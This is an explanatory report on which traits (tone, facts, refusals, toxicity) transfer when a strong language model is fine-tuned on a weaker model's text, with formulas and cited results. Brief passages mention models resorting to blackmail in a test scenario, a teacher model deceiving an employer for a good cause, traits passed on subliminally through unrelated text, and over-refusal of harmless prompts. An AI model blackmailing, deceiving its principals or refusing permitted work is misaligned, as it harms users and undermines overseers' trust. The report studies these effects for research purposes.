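# Which traits survive when a strong model is fine-tuned on a weaker model's text

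## What is compared and how transfer is measured

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Everything developers then do to turn it into an assistant is called post-training.

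Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes before reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in the standard pipeline described in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Developers collect prompts, pair each with an example answer, and continue training until the model assigns those answers a high probability. People or another language model can write the answers. When a model writes them, it is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student.

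Call the prompt *x*, the teacher's answer *y* with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, and the student's adjustable parameters θ. The quantity that SFT minimises, its loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, so a lower loss means the student gives the teacher's answer a higher probability given the prompt. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the student to change mostly where the teacher writes something the student was unlikely to write.

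*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the same loss from the aim of matching the teacher's entire probability distribution. The mismatch is measured as the average of log *p*(teacher) minus log *p*(student) over text that the teacher produces. The teacher's term does not depend on θ, so training can drop it, which leaves the SFT loss. With unlimited text and training, the ideal student would be a copy of the teacher, including its good manners and its arithmetic mistakes. The formula has no term that separates values from skills. If some traits transfer more readily in practice, the reason must lie elsewhere, such as in what the student could already do or how often each trait appears in a limited amount of text.

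### Why train a strong model on a weaker model's text

"Weak" and "strong" mean less and more capable on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning before the fine-tuning. In ordinary practice and much of the research, a weak student is trained on a strong teacher's text. Those results may not hold when the teacher is the weaker model. A weak student benefits from imitating both the skill and the conduct of a good strong teacher. A strong student may also benefit from imitating a weak teacher's conduct, but copying its level of skill would make the student less capable.

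One reason to fine-tune a strong model on a weaker model's text is that the weaker model needs less compute to generate it. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so Gemma2-9B, with 9 billion parameters, can write three answers with the compute Gemma2-27B needs for one. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared the two models on competition mathematics problems using equal compute. At the lower of their two budgets, the 9B model's answers covered 11% more of the problems and contained 86% more distinct correct solutions. They removed every solution with a wrong final answer and fine-tuned the 27B model on the rest. It learned more from the 9B model's solutions than from its own. (The two models belong to one family but, being of different sizes, do not share a base model.) The filter is important to this result because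 it removes many of the 9B model's mistakes before the 27B model is trained on them. It requires problems with known answers, so it can't be applied in the same way to tone or judgement.

Teacher text is also reusable. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) generated the teacher's answers once per dataset and then trained students of several sizes on them. A developer who has saved an older model's answers can likewise train each new base model on them at almost no extra cost.

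Fine-tuning a strong model on a weaker model's text can reduce its ability, even when both models belong to the same family. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B did 2.8% worse at coding after training on data generated by the weaker Qwen3-8B than after training on data it had generated itself.

The more ambitious motive is to transfer values. Suppose a developer has examined a small model for a long time and is satisfied with what it refuses and how it weighs harm against a goal, but doesn't yet know how a new, stronger model behaves. If training on the small model's text carried those habits across, the developer could give the stronger model values that had already been checked. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) launched the experiments in which strong models outperform the weak models that label their data. It gave a reason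 for optimism, which is that a weak supervisor may only need to draw out what the strong model already knows.

SFT text could plausibly transfer traits. For the June 2026 post *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On most safety-relevant tests, these models scored much like the production models, which had also gone through later stages of training. The team does not extend the finding to other model families.

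### Dispositions and capabilities

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, such as recalling a fact or solving an equation, while a disposition is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, make the same distinction but call dispositions "propensities", and offer tests for 28 of them, from risk aversion to the need for power. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, adds that a disposition should be stable across tasks and independent of how accurately the model performs them.

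The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the usual model in test theory, where the chance of success on an item is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). In this formula θ is ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

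$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l)) \cdot \sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

The product is high only when θ, now the strength of the propensity, lies between a lower limit *b*_l and an upper limit *b*_u. For example, an agent choosing between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500 will choose badly if it is too reckless or too cautious. Without the upper limit, the formula reduces to the capability curve. Fully copying a disposition from one model to another is therefore desirable only when the teacher's propensity lies between the two limits. If the teacher refuses too much, the student will too.

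Refusal is the clearest case where disposition and ability are hard to separate, because a model has to recognise a harmful request before it can decline it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only how the safety answers were built. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a stronger model with a different base, edited the answers, so the direction is strong to weak. One student was trained on answers that opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, and the other on answers that gave only the reason. Both refused 98% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon, the student trained with apologies helped 39% of the time and the other 71%. The student trained on reasons alone was therefore far better at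 distinguishing harmful requests from those that only sound harmful, a difference the AdvBench score doesn't show.

A refusal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a value. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) supports this with a survey of 21 existing models, which found almost no correlation between the tendency to refuse harmless requests and the tendency to comply with harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). A test of whether refusals transfer needs both harmless and harmful prompts.

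A missing skill can also be mistaken for a good disposition. The open model Olmo does not resort to blackmail in a well-known test scenario, but Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* attributes this to the model almost never noticing that blackmail is an option. A student may also acquire the outward form of a disposition without the underlying skill. Sadasivan trained Qwen3-0.6B on text from much stronger, unrelated teachers. The resulting student wrote phrases of self-correction, but after a correction it repaired its answer in 7.5% of cases, down from 10.5% before training. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues reduce the confusion between skill and disposition by using easy items, on which ability is unlikely to limit performance.

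### The transfer fraction

Comparing a refusal rate with a mathematics score requires a common scale. A simple one divides the distance the student moved by the distance it would have had to move to match its teacher:

$$\text{transfer fraction} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

A value of 0 means the student stayed where it was, and 1 means that it reached the teacher's score.

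In an invented example, a weak teacher refuses 90% of harmful requests, and the strong student refuses 40% before training and 80% after it. The transfer fraction is (80 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 0.8. In mathematics, the teacher scores 30 and the student falls from 80 to 70, so the fraction is (70 − 80) / (30 − 80), or 0.2. This small positive transfer is a loss of ten points, because a student that moves toward a weaker teacher's skill level gets worse. Someone who wants to install values would want a fraction near 1 for the values and near 0 for the skills.

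The fraction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is above 1 when the student overshoots its teacher, and below 0 when a strong student improves after training on a weak teacher's text, as might happen if the solutions were carefully filtered. The fraction is also unreliable when teacher and student start close together. If the student refuses 40% of requests and the teacher 44%, two points of random variation in the student's final score shift the fraction by 0.5. The raw scores should therefore be reported alongside the fraction, and a small starting gap is a reason to distrust it.

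### Performance gap recovered

Most weak-to-strong research uses another measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. It combines three scores on one task: the score of a weak teacher, usually a small model fine-tuned on correct answers; the score of a strong model fine-tuned on the weak teacher's labels; and the "strong ceiling", the score of the same strong model fine-tuned on correct answers instead.

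$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

PGR uses the teacher's score as its baseline, while the transfer fraction uses the student's own earlier score. A strong student that sinks to its teacher's level has a PGR of 0 and a transfer fraction of 1. Suppose the student in the mathematics example would have reached 85 if trained on correct answers. Its PGR is then (70 − 30) / (85 − 30), about 0.73, which looks like a success even though the student scores ten points lower than before. PGR was not designed to detect that loss, because it measures how far a student rises above a flawed supervisor.

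PGR also presupposes correct answers, which makes it awkward for values. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) still applied it to safety and toxicity in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, using very small models. For safety, with GPT-2 small as teacher and GPT-2 medium as student (one family, separate base models), the scores were 0.725 for the teacher, 0.750 for the student and 0.863 for the student's ceiling, giving a PGR of 0.18. But the task was to sort unsafe prompts from safe ones, which is closer to the skill of recognising harm than to the habit of refusing. For toxicity, with GPT-1 and GPT-2 models, the corresponding averages were 0.259, 0.222 and 0.200. The formula applied to those averages yields a PGR of 0.63, but their table gives 0.37, which is the share of the gap that stayed open.

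### Controls

Neither measure shows that the teacher caused the change. Fine-tuning itself can change a model's behavior. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that adapting a model to a task or a preferred style can compromise its safety. A sound study therefore also trains a copy of the student on the student's own answers. If that copy's refusal rate rises from 40% to 55% in the invented example, the training procedure accounts for 15 of the 40 points and the teacher's text for the other 25. This lowers the fraction transferred from the naive 0.8 to 0.5.

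de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, call text by the student itself on-model and text by any other model off-model. They avoid the more common "off-policy" because that label would also cover a student's rewrite of someone else's answer, and such rewrites turned out to preserve ability. Their own comparison keeps the content close to constant. GPT-4.1 wrote answers that expressed a trait such as concern for animals, and then either GPT-4.1 or the student, the unrelated and weaker Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote them. The GPT-4.1 rewrites produced the stronger trait and the lower score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

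An own-text control cannot show whether text from any other model would have had the same effect. Testing that requires a second teacher, with the opposite trait, to answer the same prompts. If the two students then diverge on the trait, it depends on which model wrote the answers. The Google DeepMind team came close to this design with 10,000 fixed prompts and a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash as the student. One set of answers came from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and others came from Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 and the mixture of models behind Olmo's training data. The student's scores for blackmail and for doubting that the year is 2026 tended to move in the direction of its teacher's scores.

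Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples. A random seed fixes that order for a given run, along with other random choices, so a result from one seed may not hold under another. Sadasivan tried five times to shift a disposition in small models by damping parts of the network, a method that involves no fine-tuning, and the only apparent success disappeared under a new seed. De la Fuente and Conmy ran three seeds for their main comparisons and treat their single-seed curves as directional evidence. Running more seeds does not correct a faulty test, though. Sadasivan's fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B seemed to gain 15.3 points on a coding benchmark when the test cut answers off at 512 tokens, but it lost 8 points when the limit was 1,024.

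Every comparison also has to state whether teacher and student share a lineage, meaning that both descend from the same base model or checkpoint. If they do, the student can acquire the teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, extended this to capabilities. They chose prompts for which the common ancestor gave two ordinary words almost equal probability, recorded which word the post-trained teacher picked, and trained the student on those single words. The student improved at scientific knowledge and reading comprehension. If a study omits the lineage, readers cannot tell whether the student may have acquired a trait this way or learned it from the content of the text.

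## Tone and format against factual knowledge

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported quality close to ChatGPT's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained similar models and scored their style and knowledge separately. They found that the style had transferred but most of the knowledge had not. The belief that style transfers between models more easily than knowledge comes largely from this paper.

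### What the copies of ChatGPT learned

The students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. ChatGPT was far stronger than all of them and didn't share a base model with any. The training text ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and came mostly from conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from ShareGPT. Each student trained on the text once, learning to predict only ChatGPT's side of the conversations.

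A pool of 71 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Using a larger student raised the ratings much more than adding training text did. But students trained on the general conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short programs) and Natural Questions (factual questions about Wikipedia topics).

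The transfer fraction puts both results on one scale. ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, so for tone and format, the teacher's score is how closely a second ChatGPT answer matched the first.

| Measure | Student before | Student after | ChatGPT | Transfer fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% | 1.0 |
| List where ChatGPT used one | 13% | 81% | 83% | 0.97 |
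| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Summary paragraph where ChatGPT wrote one | 2% | 48% | 55% | 0.87 |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 0.77 |
| Natural Questions, 7B, general conversations | 17 | 10 | 31 | −0.50 |
| Natural Questions, 13B, general conversations | 20 | 15 | 31 | −0.45 |
| Natural Questions, 7B, targeted questions | 17 | 22 | 31 | 0.36 |
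| Natural Questions, 13B, targeted questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 0.64 |

After 20 million tokens, 99% of answers had an authoritative tone. Lists transferred more slowly, appearing in 50% of answers at 20 million tokens and 81% at 150 million.

An example in the paper shows how this could mislead a rater. Asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer had the same format and was mostly right, but the student's was entirely wrong. A crowd worker paid about $15 an hour, with no training in the subject, has little chance of noticing. GPT-4's ratings, used as a second measure, showed the same trends as the human ratings.

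The average toxicity of the students' output also fell as the amount of ChatGPT training text grew. Gudibande and colleagues measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations, and they attribute the drop to the students learning to abstain as ChatGPT does. So the students picked up at least one habit relevant to safety along with the lists and the confident tone. Like a refusal rate on its own, a toxicity score doesn't measure whether the students abstained only where they should.

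The paper doesn't pair a weak teacher with a strong student, so it offers no direct evidence about that case. Its finding about tone and format seems likely to hold, because writing lists should be no harder for a stronger student. Its finding about knowledge is harder to apply. The students in the paper failed to gain facts their teacher had, whereas the concern with a strong student and a weak teacher is that the student may lose facts it already has.

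A fall in the student's score is also harder to interpret when the teacher is weaker than the student. The 13B student fell from 20 to 15 on Natural Questions while its teacher, ChatGPT, scored 31, so it wasn't copying ChatGPT's level of knowledge. If the teacher had scored 10, the same fall would give a transfer fraction of 0.5 and look as if the student had picked up the teacher's lack of knowledge. This is why experiments with a weaker teacher need the own-text control.

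### Why manner is cheap to learn

Almost any answer carries the style of the model that wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five commercial chat models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. Given only the first token of each answer, it was right about 50% of the time. Shuffling the words barely lowered accuracy, and accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the text. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% by chance. A weak teacher from the student's own family may therefore have a less distinctive style to pass on.

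Fine-tuning gives the student far more examples of the teacher's tone than of any single fact. A set of 50,000 answers, about as many as the ShareGPT conversations, demonstrates the tone 50,000 times. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) reports between 12.6 and 16.5 separate claims per answer in a fine-tuning set, depending on the version of the set. At 15 claims each, 50,000 answers contain 750,000 claims. If a test of general knowledge could draw on ten million facts (an invented but modest number), the answers would cover at most 7.5% of them, and most of those only once.

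The number of facts new to the student is smaller still. Becker and colleagues found that the base model, Qwen3-4B, could already recall 87–88% of all claims. That leaves about 94,000 unfamiliar claims in the 50,000 answers, or under 1% of the ten million. With a weak teacher and a strong student, the share of unfamiliar true claims should be even lower, though some of the teacher's claims will be false.

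The other reason is that the base model can already write in many styles, having trained on encyclopedias, forums, manuals and advertisements. Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Going from 13% to 81% means raising the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), from −1.9 to 1.45, a shift of about 3.4. Once learned, this shift applies to every prompt that calls for a list. But if the student doesn't store a fact and gives the right name a probability of, say, 1 in 10,000, reaching 81% takes a shift of 10.7, and that shift doesn't help with the next unknown fact.

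Very specific content seems to transfer least of all. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compared a student trained on a teacher's token probabilities with a baseline fine-tuned in the standard way. The teacher had memorised 1,955 training examples that the baseline had not. The student memorised only 18 of them (0.9%), even though it predicted new text better than the baseline did. The teacher was the more capable model, as is usual in distillation.

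### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Gudibande and colleagues drew the broader conclusion that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning is a light way of bringing them out. The same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this view the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with users.

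"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. People wrote nearly all the answers, so the model was not learning from another model's text. Human judges rated its responses as good as GPT-4's or better on 43% of prompts. They also preferred it to the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 answers generated by an OpenAI model. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed how to turn down a harmful request, but the model still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

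LIMA was an impressive demonstration of how little text it takes to change a model's behavior. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because it rests mostly on the kind of preference rating that had failed to detect the factual errors in the copies of ChatGPT. Its hypothesis was also vague. Critics pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving well past 1,000 examples, but it wasn't clear whether this counted against the hypothesis.

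Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a precise version. Let θ be a pretrained model's parameters and *T* a task. The complexity of reaching score δ is the length of the shortest program *P* that gets there with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

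The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of extra parameters. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper bound on it.

Some of the bounds are strikingly low. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics problems, where no base model in the study had scored above 29.6% unaided. That is far too little information to teach arithmetic, so the ability must have been there already. Other bounds are high. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, reached its best mathematics score only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' full post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made almost no difference. Post-training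 had done something substantial, then, even if it added little ability. (The developers had included training data for this same test, which probably exaggerates the effect.)

Because δ is part of the definition, the critics' observation no longer contradicts the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is now hard to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say what program length would be too long. I read it as a claim of degree, which the mathematics results support for moderate scores but not for the highest ones.

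Facts are a harder case than arithmetic because no short program can supply thousands of unrelated ones. The relevant question is how many facts a model stores but can't recall on demand. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without step-by-step thinking. The study did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what caused the failures. It does suggest that a strong student already stores many facts that fine-tuning could make easier or harder to recall, and is missing few facts of this kind that a teacher could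 supply.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares six open base models with their post-trained versions. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and compared their results with the model's own answers. The probes did well at identifying whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the models answered badly, and post-training made their answers worse on average. The probes were again close to perfect at identifying whether a negated statement was true. Several base models answered this question poorly, and post-training fixed their answers. In both cases the information was present in the activations before and after post-training. Post-training mainly changed how that information affected the answers.

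That is qualified support for the hypothesis. But Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments about news texts to a fine-tuning set. The student's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages. Fine-tuning meant to draw out what a model already knows can evidently make its answers worse on some kinds of text, even when every training label is correct.

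### How fine-tuning damages stored facts

Fine-tuning can make a model forget facts it already knew, so it does more than expose existing knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, using answers from Wikipedia data and no teacher model. In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on familiar facts held out of training peaked at 93%. As it then began to learn the new facts, its accuracy on the held-out familiar facts dropped by about 15 points. This drop did not occur when the training set contained only familiar facts. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

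Kaplan and colleagues trace the damage to interference between similar names. They taught the model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. With a million new facts, the city-like names cost 39 points of accuracy on real cities and the identifiers at most 4. A simple model of memory accounts for the difference. Let *k* be the vector that represents a place inside the network and *u* the vector for a country. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of country *y* as an answer for Milan by

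$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average country vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how alike the two places look to the network. When it is large, Milan drifts toward Greece too. A random identifier has little overlap with Milan, so learning its country leaves Milan almost untouched.

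The formula implies a risk from weak teachers, although none of these studies tested it. A weaker model will sometimes state a falsehood about something the student knows. The false claim and the stored fact then share a subject, so their overlap is as large as it can be. The harm is limited because a teacher's stray error may occur only once, whereas Kaplan and colleagues needed several passes before new facts took hold.

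Updating only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, taught the model how to answer but almost no new facts. Accuracy was 94.6% on the familiar training questions, 1% on the unfamiliar ones and 93.1% on the held-out facts. Attention-only training also limited the loss of factual accuracy on ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, whose answers came from a stronger and unrelated model, the 1.5B student lost 7.4 points of factual accuracy from its peak with standard SFT and 0.9 with attention-only training. Answer quality improved less with attention-only training, which raised the preference score from 38.8% to 47.2%, compared with 50.5% for standard SFT.

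In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five LLaMA models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on factual questions, again without a teacher model. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples and was up to 14% lower with 1,920. Accuracy often recovered when they restored the parameters that had changed most to the values they had before fine-tuning, and up to 90% of the total parameter change contributed nothing to factual accuracy.

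The decline that Ye and colleagues found even with fairly familiar training facts seems to conflict with the stable result in Kaplan and colleagues' control because the two papers average over different questions. Ye and colleagues include facts the model barely knows, while Kaplan and colleagues test only facts it knows firmly. On the firmly known facts in Ye and colleagues' test, LLaMA-3-8B scored 93% after training on familiar facts and 83% after training on unfamiliar ones, which is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' results.

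Some of the lost knowledge is hidden rather than erased. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) fine-tuned one version of Llama-3.1-8B on facts it didn't know and another on facts it did. On new questions of the same type, the first scored 24.8% and the second 38.5%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the scores to 39.0% and 42.2%, closing most of the gap. The researchers chose the examples that helped the weaker version most, which inflates the result, and the same method widened the gap on MMLU-style questions. Still, if fine-tuning had erased the facts, a prompt about other facts could not have restored them.

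Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also teaches a student model to answer whether or not it knows the facts. Becker and colleagues took crowd-written answers, had GPT-5-mini rewrite them, and trained a student, Qwen3-4B, on versions that differed in how many of the claims it already knew. Every version contained the same 302 examples of refusing to answer. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the student trained on known claims declined 214 times, and 52% of the claims in its remaining answers were correct. The student trained on unknown claims declined 4 times, and 39% of the claims in its remaining answers were correct.

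Fine-tuning can teach a student to guess when the writer of the text knows more than the student, even if nobody wrote guessing into the text. Gudibande and colleagues suggested that it may therefore be better not to imitate a more knowledgeable model. This gives weak teachers an unexpected advantage, because a strong student already knows most of what a weak teacher correctly asserts and so should be less likely to learn to guess. But if the weak teacher admits ignorance where the student knows the answer, the student may learn to withhold it.

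### Coverage

Gudibande and colleagues showed ChatGPT sample questions from the Natural Questions validation set and asked it for similar ones with short answers. They produced only 6,000 examples this way, but a 13B model trained on them improved from 20 to 27 on the test, closing 64% of the gap with ChatGPT. This result is the main qualification to their headline finding that imitation did not seem to pass on the teacher's knowledge, since the student improved when its training text was aimed at the right kind of question.

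The student probably did not learn many of the tested facts from those examples, since there were only 6,000 and they were meant to be distinct from the sample questions. It more likely learned to give the brief answers that score well on the test. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected words exactly, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute some of the losses elsewhere to a mismatch between a conversational style and the format of the tests. If the student mainly learned format, part of the fall from 20 to 15 also came from a change in how the model answered. Ye and colleagues found that training LLaMA-3-8B on 1,920 facts it did not know left its accuracy on *other* unknown facts at 1.75%, which also suggests that the student learned few of the tested facts.

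Fine-tuning can pass on facts when the text contains them and training repeats them. Kaplan and colleagues' student model reached 94.6% accuracy on the 8,000 facts it had not known. Unlike a tone, which generalises from any sample of answers to all the rest, each fact has to be in the training text.

The training objective also matters. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. Each model's teacher was a copy of it that had received extra training, so the two had the same size and base, and the teacher was stronger by design. The "facts" were tables of random digits. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for each possible next token. With the usual objective, called reverse KL, students answered only 13% of single questions about the new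 tables, but they learned a new way of combining steps almost completely. The amount of information was not the obstacle, because five tables of 100 digits each hold about 1,660 bits, less than the short program that unlocked Olmo's arithmetic.

Reverse KL averages the mismatch between the two models over the student's own predictions:

$$\sum_y p_{\text{student}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(y)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}$$

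This form of distillation averages over the student's predictions, so if the student gives the correct digit almost no probability, training exerts almost no direct pull toward it. Forward KL, the measure of mismatch behind the SFT loss, averages over the teacher's predictions, so the pull toward the correct digit stays at full strength even when the student finds it unlikely. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, much of the factual transfer returned. SFT can therefore teach factual claims that this form of distillation misses, including a weak teacher's false ones.

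Coverage matters for dispositions as well as facts. A confident tone appears in nearly every answer, but a refusal appears only when someone asks for something objectionable. If 1% of 50,000 prompts do, the student gets 500 demonstrations, far more than the 13 in LIMA. A teacher's readiness to deceive an employer for a good cause might never come up. In terms of the text's visible content, such a trait is like an obscure fact, and a developer who wants to pass it on has to write prompts that bring it out.

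## Refusals, toxicity and social bias

Answers to ordinary questions rarely contain a refusal, an insult or a stereotype. If training on such answers changes a student's refusals, toxicity or social bias, the student may have inherited the change from its teacher, or fine-tuning may have disrupted the student's existing behaviour. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) provides much of the evidence for distinguishing these two causes, and it includes a case where a strong student learns from a weak teacher's text.

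### Toxicity and length overshoot the teacher

Two teachers, LLaMA2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, each answered the 52,000 Alpaca prompts, which are neutral, open-ended instructions. Three students (LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mixtral) then trained separately on each set of answers, using a method that updates only a small number of added parameters. Mixtral (35 billion effective parameters, according to the paper) was the strongest, averaging 70.2 on seven reasoning benchmarks, against 62.9 for LLaMA2-13B and 60.0 for LLaMA2-7B. No two of these models share a base, although the LLaMA2 models are from the same family. Training Mixtral on LLaMA2-7B's text is therefore a true weak-to-strong case. In two of the six pairings, the student trained on its own answers, which provides the own-text control.

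To measure toxicity, the researchers took 300 highly toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts and had each model continue every opening 25 times. The score is the toxicity of each opening's most toxic continuation, averaged over the openings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Teacher's own score | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | itself | 71.7 | 71.7 | 64.4 |
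| LLaMA2-7B | Mixtral | 71.7 | 65.2 | 77.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | LLaMA2-7B | 64.2 | 71.7 | 79.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mixtral | 64.2 | 65.2 | 80.5 |
| Mixtral | LLaMA2-7B | 65.2 | 71.7 | 86.5 |
| Mixtral | itself | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Toxicity rose in five of the six pairings. In the weak-to-strong case, the share of openings that drew at least one toxic continuation from Mixtral rose from 70% to 99%, which the paper reports as a relative increase of about 40%.

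Mixtral's score moved in its weak teacher's direction, but by more than three times the distance to the teacher's score (a transfer fraction of 3.3). LLaMA2-7B became more toxic after training on a less toxic model's text, for a fraction of −0.8. LLaMA2-13B provides the clearest evidence because it was trained on each teacher's answers to the same prompts. Its toxicity rose about 16 points with either teacher and ended slightly higher with the less toxic one. If toxicity had come from the teacher, it should have ended higher with the more toxic one.

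Answer length followed the same pattern. Mixtral's answers to 100 test prompts grew from an average of 148 tokens to 346 after training on LLaMA2-7B's text, although LLaMA2-7B itself averaged only 197. LLaMA2-7B's answers grew from 197 tokens to 330 after training on text from Mixtral, whose own answers were shorter. Both models' answers became slightly shorter when they were trained on their own answers instead. The paper reports a single score per pairing and no spread between runs, but the length changes are too large and consistent to attribute easily to chance.

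### A skill that fell toward the weak teacher's level

Shimabucoro and colleagues say that training had no large effect on general performance. That holds for the LLaMA2 students, whose benchmark averages moved by less than two points. But Mixtral's average fell from 70.2 to 65.6 after training on LLaMA2-7B's text, compared with 69.4 after training on its own. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, training on LLaMA2-7B's text lowered Mixtral's score from 62.7 to 50.9. LLaMA2-7B itself scored 43.8, so the transfer fraction is 0.62, or 0.46 after subtracting the loss from training on Mixtral's own text.

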